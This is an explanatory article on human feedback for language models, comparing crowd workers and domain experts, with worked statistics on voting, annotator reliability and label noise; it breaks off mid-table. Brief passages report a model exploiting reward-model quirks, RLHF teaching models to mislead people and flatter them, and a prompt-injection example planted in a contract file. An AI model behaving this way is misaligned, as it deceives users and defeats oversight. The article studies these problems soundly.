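# Domain experts and crowd workers as sources of feedback for language model systems

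## What is human feedback on a language model, and who gives it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. After this training, the model can continue a passage plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a person asks. Developers then use human feedback to turn the model into an assistant and to decide whether the assistant is fit to use. Human feedback is any judgement, correction or example that a person gives about a model's inputs or outputs, for use in training or evaluation. The definition includes inputs because a garbled question can spoil a training example as much as a bad answer can.

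The people who give feedback differ widely in what they know. Crowd workers take short tasks through an online platform and do not have to prove that they know the subject they are judging. Domain experts, such as physicians who judge medical advice, have training or work experience in the subject. Experts are scarcer and cost more, so anyone who builds or adapts a language model system has to decide whose judgement to collect and for what purpose.

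### The forms feedback takes

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers its employees' questions about contracts. On 20 January an office manager asks whether the company can leave its contract with a cleaning supplier at the end of March. The contract renews every 1 April unless one side gives ninety days' written notice, so the right answer is that the notice deadline passed about three weeks ago.

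A company lawyer could give feedback on this exchange in several ways. She could write the answer she wants the assistant to give, as a demonstration for the model to imitate. She could make a correction, such as fixing the date in the assistant's draft. She could give the draft a rating, say 3 out of 7, or make a preference comparison by reading two drafts and picking the better one. She could score the draft against a rubric, a written list of criteria, with three points for finding the notice clause, two for working out the deadline and one for telling the manager whom to ask next. Or she could give the draft a pass-or-fail label based only on whether it states the deadline correctly.

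Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But comparisons carry less information than they seem to, because the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may have the same flaw. The feedback software company Argilla dealt with this in *Bringing LLM Fine-Tuning and RLHF to Everyone* (2023) by adding an optional box where the judge could write a proper answer when neither of the two was helpful and correct.

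### Where each form enters

The usual sequence of training steps comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which people wrote demonstrations and the developers trained the model to reproduce them. This step used about 13,000 prompts. Corrected answers can also be used in this step, since they are demonstrations written from a draft.

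Next, people ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many preference comparisons. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to human choices. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

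$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5. A lead of one point gives A a probability of 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$, which is about 0.05 if the chosen answer already leads by three points and about 3.05 if it trails by three. As Lambert notes, only differences matter: add ten to every reward and no prediction changes. A high reward is therefore no certificate that an answer is good.

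The reward model learns to predict which draft its judges will prefer. If 73 of 100 judges prefer one draft, the model fits their choices by scoring that draft about one point higher. The lead is the same whether they prefer the draft with the right deadline or a fluent draft with the wrong one, because the formula has no term for whether the deadline is right.

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a real failure of roughly this kind. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on crowd workers' choices and tested them on a separate set of comparisons. The reward model scored the better answer higher 86% of the time. Its worst error was on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance, and the other explained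 the Electoral College at length but gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 is a majority). The reward model scored the second much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it was unlike the machine-written text in the training data, which may explain part of the error. But in the other confident mistakes, the model also scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest "I don't know".

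In the last training step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. If the judges made a consistent mistake in their comparisons, the algorithm trains the language model to repeat it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, still needs people's comparisons but trains on them without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also use rubric grades as the score.

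Evaluation before release needs a more absolute measure than preference, because a win over another model does not show that an answer is usable. Ouyang and colleagues still used preference as their main measure, but their labellers also scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how someone might use the text. Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

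After a system is released, people give feedback on the answers it produces in use. An office manager using the system can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a lawyer can read a sample of the week's answers and label each one pass or fail. Some developers use this data in the next round of training, and others use it only to measure how well the system is doing.

### Who can judge

Six kinds of judge could look at the cleaning contract. A data vendor is a company that recruits and manages people to produce feedback for model developers. An in-house expert is a domain expert employed by the organisation that builds or deploys the system. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs. The kinds overlap in practice, since a vendor may well supply a lawyer.

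| Judge | Knows the subject (contracts)? | Knows the product (the assistant and company rules)? | Knows the user (the office manager)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | No proof of it | Only from the task instructions | Guesses from the question |
| Vendor contractor | Anything from nothing to professional level | From instructions and some weeks of practice | Guesses from the question |
| Outside expert | Yes, in general | Little before a briefing | Knows similar clients |
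| In-house expert | Yes, including this company's contracts | Usually well | Often a colleague |
| End user | Often not, hence the question | From daily use | Completely |
| AI judge | Broadly, with uneven reliability | Whatever the developer puts in its prompt | Whatever the developer puts in its prompt |

No source in the table is strong in every column. The in-house lawyer comes closest, but she has the least time to spare. The manager's thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer was clear, but almost no evidence that it gave the right deadline. An AI judge costs little per answer, but someone has to check it against people's labels before relying on it.

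OpenAI encountered the gaps in this table when it built InstructGPT. Its labellers wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations, but most of the prompts for the rankings came from customers. The labellers could not see where a customer would use an answer, so they had to infer from the prompt what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these inferences might be wrong. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, which was sensible but tended to remove the hardest specialist questions from the data.

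### What the feedback is for: aligned and robust systems

Developers usually aim for an aligned system, meaning one that does what its users and operators legitimately want, within agreed limits. Ouyang and colleagues adopted a common definition of alignment, in which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They replaced honesty with truthfulness, reasoning that people can check a model's statements against the world but cannot look up what it believes.

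The definition does not specify whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of their labellers, of the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions, and of the customers who sent most of the prompts. They did not argue that these were the right people. The contract assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the manager wants quick approval and the legal department wants caution.

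A system is robust if it keeps behaving well on unusual, changed or hostile inputs. Much of the attention now goes to hostile inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers tests of robustness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in a contract file for any AI reading it to report that early termination is impossible.

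Reward models can also fail to be robust. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for optimisation gave higher scores than the other, which means the language model had begun to exploit quirks of one set of judgements.

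### From forty contractors to a professional workforce

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers (with a soft cutoff of 75% on both), how well they answered delicate prompts, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. The screening did not test knowledge of law, medicine or any other profession. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time. A second group, hired through the same suppliers without the screening, agreed with each other 77% of the time, so the screening did not make labels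 more consistent.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For everyday requests, feedback from ordinary careful readers was evidently enough to produce a large improvement.

Anthropic supervised the workers who gave feedback on its early assistant even more lightly. Bai and colleagues recruited them on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 20 people at first produced some 80% of the data. They let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and spot-checked their writing but not which answers they preferred. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. This arrangement produced a lot of data quickly,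 and for about five weeks Anthropic updated the models roughly weekly with new comparisons.

By 2025, vendors were recruiting professionals in large numbers. Mercor, one of the biggest, took on more than 30,000 contractors that year, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 its chief executive said the network had over 100,000 physicians, lawyers, engineers and scientists, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. This is the company's own count of everyone in its network, and the number working on a given day may be much smaller.

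The task has changed along with the people who do it. Experts now write cases hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao draws on cases from her own practice, asks questions both as a patient and as a doctor, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics they write after consulting others in their field. The older kind of work continues too, and Anthropic's 2026 system card still lists crowd workers for choosing between answers, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

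### Three claims from 2023

Well before that hiring wave, Daniel Vila Suero argued for using experts, and a company's own experts in particular, in a June 2023 workshop, *Building and Curating Datasets for RLHF and LLM Fine-tuning* (Vila Suero, 2023). Vila Suero was chief executive and co-founder of Argilla, whose software let organisations collect feedback from their own people. The code was open source, but Argilla had paying enterprise customers. When the model-sharing company Hugging Face bought the firm, Vila Suero (2024) promised those customers new features in *Argilla is joining Hugging Face*. Metz (2024) reported the price as $10 million in *Hugging Face CEO says he hears from 10 AI founders a week*. Argilla stood to gain if companies stopped outsourcing, so Vila Suero's claims need support from people who were not selling the alternative.

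The first claim is that domain experts will become more relevant because feedback on these models is getting harder to give. Vila Suero expected developers to need less feedback, of higher quality. The best evidence in the talk was a study of small models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers were misled by the imitations' confident style and rated them highly, although their answers contained false statements and they did no better on standard language tasks than the same models without the imitation training. The study shows that crowd workers misjudged the answers, but not that experts would have caught the errors. Supporting the claim would also require evidence that experts' advantage grows as outputs get harder to judge.

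On privacy, Vila Suero said only that "you need privacy" and that feedback from experts inside the organisation would therefore be very important. The contract assistant's logs, for example, would hold prices, disputes and names that a company would rather not send to a vendor. This doesn't settle whether any colleague may read them, since an employee who asks about the terms of her own dismissal might prefer that a stranger read her question.

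The third claim is that collecting feedback costs less than people assume, especially if a team starts during its first experiments and its data staff work with its experts. Vila Suero gave no prices and argued from small datasets, chiefly that of a project called LIMA, which got a model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Vila Suero doubted, though, that so few would do as much for alignment. The talk also gave a less encouraging example, a public dataset called Dolly, for which employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 prompts and answers. Argilla and a group of volunteers later repaired more than 400 faulty entries in it. In some types of task, more than a tenth of the examples were bad, partly because employees had misunderstood the task. One employee, who was supposed to show how to extract a fact from a short passage, had pasted in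 text from Wikipedia.

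## When can many non-experts replace one expert?

Suppose the company lawyer has no time to check the contract assistant's drafts. The company could ask five crowd workers whether each draft states the notice deadline correctly and go with the majority answer. Any one worker may be wrong more often than the lawyer, but the majority can be more reliable than the individual workers. This depends on how often each worker is right and whether the workers tend to make the same mistakes.

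### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Assume that each judge is right with probability $p$, and that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority of five is right when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose four, and one way for all five to be right. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

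$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

For any odd number of judges $n$, the formula is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to choose $k$ judges out of $n$. Eleven judges of this quality are right 92% of the time. Political scientists call this the jury theorem, and the French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785.

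Under the same formula, adding judges makes the majority vote less accurate when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five judges is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 25% of the time.

Most real workloads contain both kinds of item. Suppose 80% of the assistant's drafts concern simple contracts, on which each worker is right 90% of the time. For the other 20%, the correct judgment depends on something like an automatic renewal clause, and each worker is right 35% of the time.

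| Judges voting | Each right 70% | Each right 40% | Easy items (each right 90%) | Hard items (each right 35%) | Mixed workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 90% | 35% | 79% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 97% | 28% | 83% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 99% | 24% | 84% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | over 99.9% | 15% | 83% |

With five votes, accuracy on the mixed workload rises from 79% to 84%, but accuracy on the hard items falls from 35% to 24%. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this drop. Going from five votes to eleven lowers overall accuracy too, because accuracy on the easy items is already close to 100%. As more votes are added, overall accuracy approaches 80%, with the crowd getting every easy item right and every hard item wrong. A single expert who was right 85% of the time on both easy and hard items would be more accurate overall than a crowd of any size.

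### When judges share a mistake

The assumption that workers make independent mistakes is usually the weaker one. Crowd workers read the same instructions, lack the same knowledge and respond to the same surface cues, such as the confident style that led some of them to overrate imitations of ChatGPT. If five workers don't know to look for a notice period, all five will see that a contract runs to the end of March and approve a draft saying the company can leave then.

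Suppose again that each judge is right 70% of the time, but that 15% of the drafts mislead every judge. On the other drafts, the judges err independently and are each right about 82% of the time. A majority of five is then right on 96% of those drafts and on none of the misleading ones, or 81% of all drafts. A team could easily miss the difference between this and the 84% for independent judges. But adding more judges can never raise the crowd's accuracy above 85%, whereas the accuracy of independent judges would approach 100%. If the judges shared all their mistakes, five of them would be right 70% of the time, the same as one.

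### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A simple majority vote also wastes information, because it counts careful and careless judges equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to tell them apart when nobody knows the right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the method was developed to infer patients' true responses from the answers that different people had recorded, and it has been widely used in crowdsourcing ever since.

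It seems odd that disagreements alone could reveal who is reliable, but a small case shows how. Take three judges who pass or fail drafts, each equally accurate on good and bad ones. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, they agree at the rate $a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. This rearranges to

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

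Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of drafts, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.64$, so $2p_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second judge and 60% for the third.

If good and bad drafts are equally common, the best way to combine such votes is to weight each by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy. The weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the first judge outvotes the other two together. The weighted vote therefore always matches the first judge's vote and is right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for a simple majority.

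Dawid and Skene's full model gives each judge a confusion matrix, a table of how often that judge gives each label when the truth is this or that. A lenient worker might pass 95% of good drafts and 50% of bad ones, for example. The procedure, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out, goes back and forth between two steps. It starts from a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and fills in each judge's matrix by comparing that judge's labels with the guess. Then it uses the matrices to work out how probable each true label is for each item:

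$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$ is the probability that judge $m$ gives the label $z_{im}$ when the true label is $k$. The improved guess yields better matrices, and the steps repeat until the estimates converge.

The method can fail badly because it relies on most judges being better than chance, which is not true on the hard contracts in the table. Without that assumption, there is no way to choose between two solutions. In the three-judge case, 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which corresponds to judges who are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. They would agree with one another at exactly the same rates.

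It also assumes that judges err independently and behave the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. If four workers share a misconception and the lawyer does not, the four confirm one another and the lawyer looks unreliable. An extension called GLAD adds a number for how easy each item is, so that a judge with ability $\alpha$ labels an item of easiness $\beta$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$. But *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the data are enough to determine the parameters of such richer models. It also notes that the original algorithm had no guarantee of finding the right answer, though later researchers have given proofs for versions of the basic model.

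*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning that it treats chance patterns in the sample as habits of the judge. With five possible labels, the model has to estimate 20 numbers for each judge, so a version with one accuracy figure per judge is safer. Judges also need to label many of the same items. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes how a reliable annotator who shares items with only five others looks unreliable if three of the five are poor.

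*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested a related method, which also infers reliability from the pattern of votes, on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people comparing the movements of a virtual robot. Most of these simulated judges were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. The method beat a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The gain was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and larger where the judges differed more in quality. These gains are modest, and the conditions were favourable because every judge labelled every pair. For language models, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) builds reliability estimates into preference training and reports better results. One of its two datasets did not record which annotator gave which label, so the study had to use a rough substitute. Data teams can avoid this by storing an anonymous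 annotator identifier with every judgement.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Many teams judge the quality of their labels by inter-annotator agreement. Raw agreement flatters judges who give the same label most of the time, because they would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if each judge handed out the same labels at random. Suppose two judges label 100 drafts, agree on 80, and each pass 70. By chance both would pass a draft with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the judges still agreed on 80 drafts but each passed 90, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be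 slightly negative, at −0.11.

People judging chatbot answers tend to agree only moderately. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's comparison data, with two students per item. Agreement, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 when students rated single answers and 0.43 when they compared two answers and said how much better one was. So comparisons were no more consistent than ratings, though they are reputed to be. Kappa rose above 0.70 after the researchers removed the items with the largest disagreements, about a tenth of the total. Removing those items was bound to raise kappa, and it doesn't make the remaining labels more accurate.

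Kappa measures agreement between workers, so it cannot detect a mistake they share. Two workers who both approve every draft that misses a notice deadline agree perfectly about those drafts. Even when mistakes are independent, two judges who are each right 65% of the time agree on 54.5% of items, and so do two judges who are each right 35% of the time. Only a comparison with trusted labels can show which pair is more accurate.

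Asking judges to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited through Prolific to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't object in 91% of these cases, and many praised specific merits of the substituted answer. Wu did not test experts, who might hold firmer views about answers in their own field.

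### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Some wrong labels will get into the training data whatever the team does. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the usual share of wrong preferences at 20% to 40%, but datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated 1.4% for one public collection, 39% for the comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered, and 48% for one drawn from Reddit. If 48% of the Reddit labels were wrong, they would be little better than coin tosses, so that estimate probably counts some differences of taste as errors.

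The damage depends on whether the errors are random. Let $P$ be the true probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, and let $e$ be the chance that a slip of attention flips the label. The recorded label favours A either because the judge preferred A and made no slip, or because the judge preferred B and did:

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use an equivalent formula. When 30% of labels are flipped ($e = 0.3$), a true preference $P$ of 95% becomes 68%, and the better answer's lead in the reward model shrinks from about three points to about three quarters of a point. The better answer still scores higher as long as $e$ is below one half. More data can compensate for the smaller lead, but recovering $P$ with the same precision takes at least $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many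 labels. That is about 3 times as many when 20% are flipped, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

Experiments show this flattening. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy at picking the preferred answer, but their predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect label errors. When Wu flipped 10% of labels, the accuracy of a small reward model fell by less than one percentage point. The preferred answer's average lead had halved once 16% of labels were flipped for the small model, and once 33% were flipped for a larger one.

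The flatter signal eventually harms the answers that users see. Gao and colleagues trained language models on summarising and dialogue, and measured how often the trained models beat their versions from before preference training. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Wang and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 20 answers and compared the choice with the language model's default answer. With 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, in addition to any errors already in the data, the choice won 80%, 78% and 70% of the time for one model. For a smaller one it won 63%, 56% and 44%, so at 40% the reward model's choices were worse than the default answers. A training formula that allows for random flips raised the 44% to 58%.

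Consistent errors in one direction are harder to correct. If most workers prefer a fluent draft with the wrong deadline, more labels from them only strengthen that preference in the reward model. Wang and colleagues' correction cannot help, because it requires fewer than half the labels on any item to be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work in similar circumstances can share such errors because of their own condition while judging. The bias may be as small as a shift from 50% to 53% on a single pair, but reinforcement learning can make it more visible in the model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process for flattery, in which biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a model that agrees with users too readily.

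Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's test scores hardly changed when its training ratings were all shifted by the same amount, as they would be if a judge were equally generous to every answer. But a judge who is too generous to confident answers in particular changes what the model learns.

Results from two of the experiments seem to conflict on how much the kind of error matters. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with errors that fell mainly on close pairs and found similar harm at the same error rate. Wu flipped the closest 30% of pairs and nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues' simulated judges were at worst guessing on close pairs, whereas Wu reversed every one of them. A crowd that consistently gets hard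 comparisons backwards does more harm than one that guesses, because it trains the model to prefer the worse response instead of just adding noise.

Filtering has a similar limit. Gao and colleagues discarded the pairs on which a reference model was least confident. This helped with errors on close pairs but not with random flips. The same model had also defined the correct answers, and a company that already had such a model would have little need for judges.

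### Where crowds have matched experts

Crowds do best on judgements that need no special knowledge. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to do five labelling tasks that experts had already done, such as rating the emotion in a headline and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For emotion, the average of about four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's ratings. Any fluent reader can do these tasks, so the workers' mistakes were mostly lapses and differences of taste, which averaging removes.

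*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds on a task that looks more like expert work. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. About 1,100 Americans rated the same articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. That correlation was only about 0.62, so the bar was not very high. Political balance probably helped, because partisan errors in opposite directions cancel. The result covers news stories, which ordinary readers could find plausible or absurd. They would have much less to go on when judging a notice period.

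*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Regensburg, shows how a change in the task can open a gap between crowd workers and an expert. The researchers compared four sets of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Crowd workers and students each worked in groups of three, and a majority vote decided each group's labels. A language model labelled the sentences five times, also with a vote. The expert, a doctoral student whose expertise was in this kind of labelling and not in restaurants, revised an existing set of labels. The researchers then trained models on each set and tested them on 924 sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled.

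In the simpler version, annotators picked a topic such as food or service and said whether the comment was positive or negative. In the harder version, they also marked the exact phrase naming the thing under review. The scores below, out of 100, are for the strongest fine-tuned model.

| Source of training labels | Topic and sentiment | Exact phrase as well |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
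| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The crowd scored within a point of the expert on the simple labels but six points lower on the exact phrases. With an older type of model, the gap on exact phrases was almost 13 points. Crowd workers often marked too much text or split one phrase into several. A vote among three people can't correct this well, because labels with different boundaries don't count as agreement and are dropped. The expert and the test set's annotators both followed the revised guidelines, which may explain part of the expert's lead.

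Voting did remove one kind of error from the students' labels. Two students misread the guidelines and marked a topic as neutral whenever a sentence didn't mention it. Agreement fell to about 51% in two of the five batches, yet models trained on the students' majority labels did as well as the other models on the simple task. The language model's repeated labels agreed with each other 97% of the time on that task, but this was mostly the model repeating itself, and its labels were no better for training than the students'.

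Better task design can also reduce the need for experts. In machine translation, the most detailed human evaluation has specialists mark every error and classify it using a long list of types. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) drops the classification. Annotators mark each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. In a test on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator, this method was faster and cheaper than the specialists' evaluation and matched its quality. The annotators still had to know both languages, but they no longer had to master the classification scheme. A company could do something similar by having the lawyer fill in a card with the date, then asking workers whether a draft gives that date.

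### Choosing whom to ask

A team could also choose between a crowd and an expert for each item rather than for the whole set. For example, it could send a question about notice periods to the lawyer and one about the tone of a reply to an office manager. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied this choice in simulation. They gave a learning program four artificial teachers, each reliable in one region of the task and increasingly erratic farther from it. The program had to learn from the teachers' comparisons alone how to balance a pole on a cart and how to make a figure walk.

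The program earned an average reward of 396 on the first task and 259 on the second when it asked a teacher at random, and 756 and 890 when it always asked the teacher who knew most about the comparison. The balancing results varied widely between runs, so the walking task is stronger evidence. No teacher could reliably judge comparisons that spanned two specialities. For the contract assistant, one such comparison would be between a legally exact but unreadable draft and a clear draft with a wrong date. It would be better to ask about accuracy and clarity separately.

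The program could pick the right teacher because Daniels-Koch and Freedman told it how expert each one was. They acknowledge that this isn't possible with real people, because an algorithm cannot observe their expertise directly. A company can use job titles as a guide and check them by giving each judge a few items from the gold set in each subject and recording a separate score for each.

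## Does expertise matter more as outputs become harder to judge?

Vila Suero's first claim was that experts would become more relevant as feedback on language models got harder to give. If $A_E(d)$ and $A_L(d)$ are the accuracy of expert and lay judges on outputs of difficulty $d$, the experts' lead is

$$G(d) = A_E(d) - A_L(d)$$

and the claim needs it to rise with $d$. It can't rise forever. Once an output is so hard that the experts are guessing too, the lead falls back to zero. So the claim can hold only where experts can still check the answer, a range that shrinks as models catch up with them.

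### How looking right comes apart from being right

People who can check an answer can judge it by whether it is right, but those who can't have to rely on visible qualities such as fluency, detail and confidence. This works fairly well with weak models, since an answer full of errors is often clumsy too. Better models write well whether or not they are right, and lay readers' ability to check answers has not kept up.

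The formula for preference comparisons can show what this does to training. Suppose a judge's choice depends on how far answer A leads answer B in correctness and in style:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a\,\Delta_{correct} + b\,\Delta_{style})$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly a lead in correctness and a lead in style, respectively, affect the judge's choice. Suppose draft A gives the right notice deadline in one blunt sentence, and draft B gives a wrong one in three friendly paragraphs. A leads by one point on correctness and trails by one on style. A lawyer who gives correctness a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1 picks A 88% of the time. An office worker who can barely check the date, and whose weights are 0.5 and 1, picks A only 38% of the time. A reward model trained on the office worker's choices learns the same weights, so it rewards the language model twice as much for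 a point of style as for a point of correctness.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between an answer's correctness, its approval by a person with limited time, and its score from a reward model that imitates such people. Training raises the score, but it improves correctness only as far as the score tracks correctness. A model can also raise its score by becoming more persuasive.

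An answer can be hard to judge because judging it takes specialist knowledge, because there is a lot to read, or because the error is small. For the cleaning contract, the reader may need to know about automatic renewal, and a lawyer already does. If the contract runs to sixty pages, she won't read it much faster than the office manager, although she will have a better idea of which pages to skip. If one digit in a date is wrong, she will catch it only if she redoes the calculation, and the manager could do that too once someone had pointed out the clause.

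### Questions that take specialist knowledge

Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by domain experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises their results. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for problems the experts identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

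Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, the experts knew the answer to about 53% of the questions and the outsiders to only about 12%, even with half an hour and a search engine.

GPQA set out to collect questions that searching would not solve, so a large gap between experts and outsiders was partly a result of its design. The design contributes even more to the gap in GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, because it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPQA shows that such questions exist, but a company still has to find out how many of its own users' questions are like them.

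Machine translation is a more direct test of the claim, because the outputs ranged from weak to excellent. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers and professional translators scored the same news translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. Both groups could see the surrounding document. Each text had ten translations, some by people and some by machines. The texts comprised 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English.

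| Translation | Crowd workers' score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
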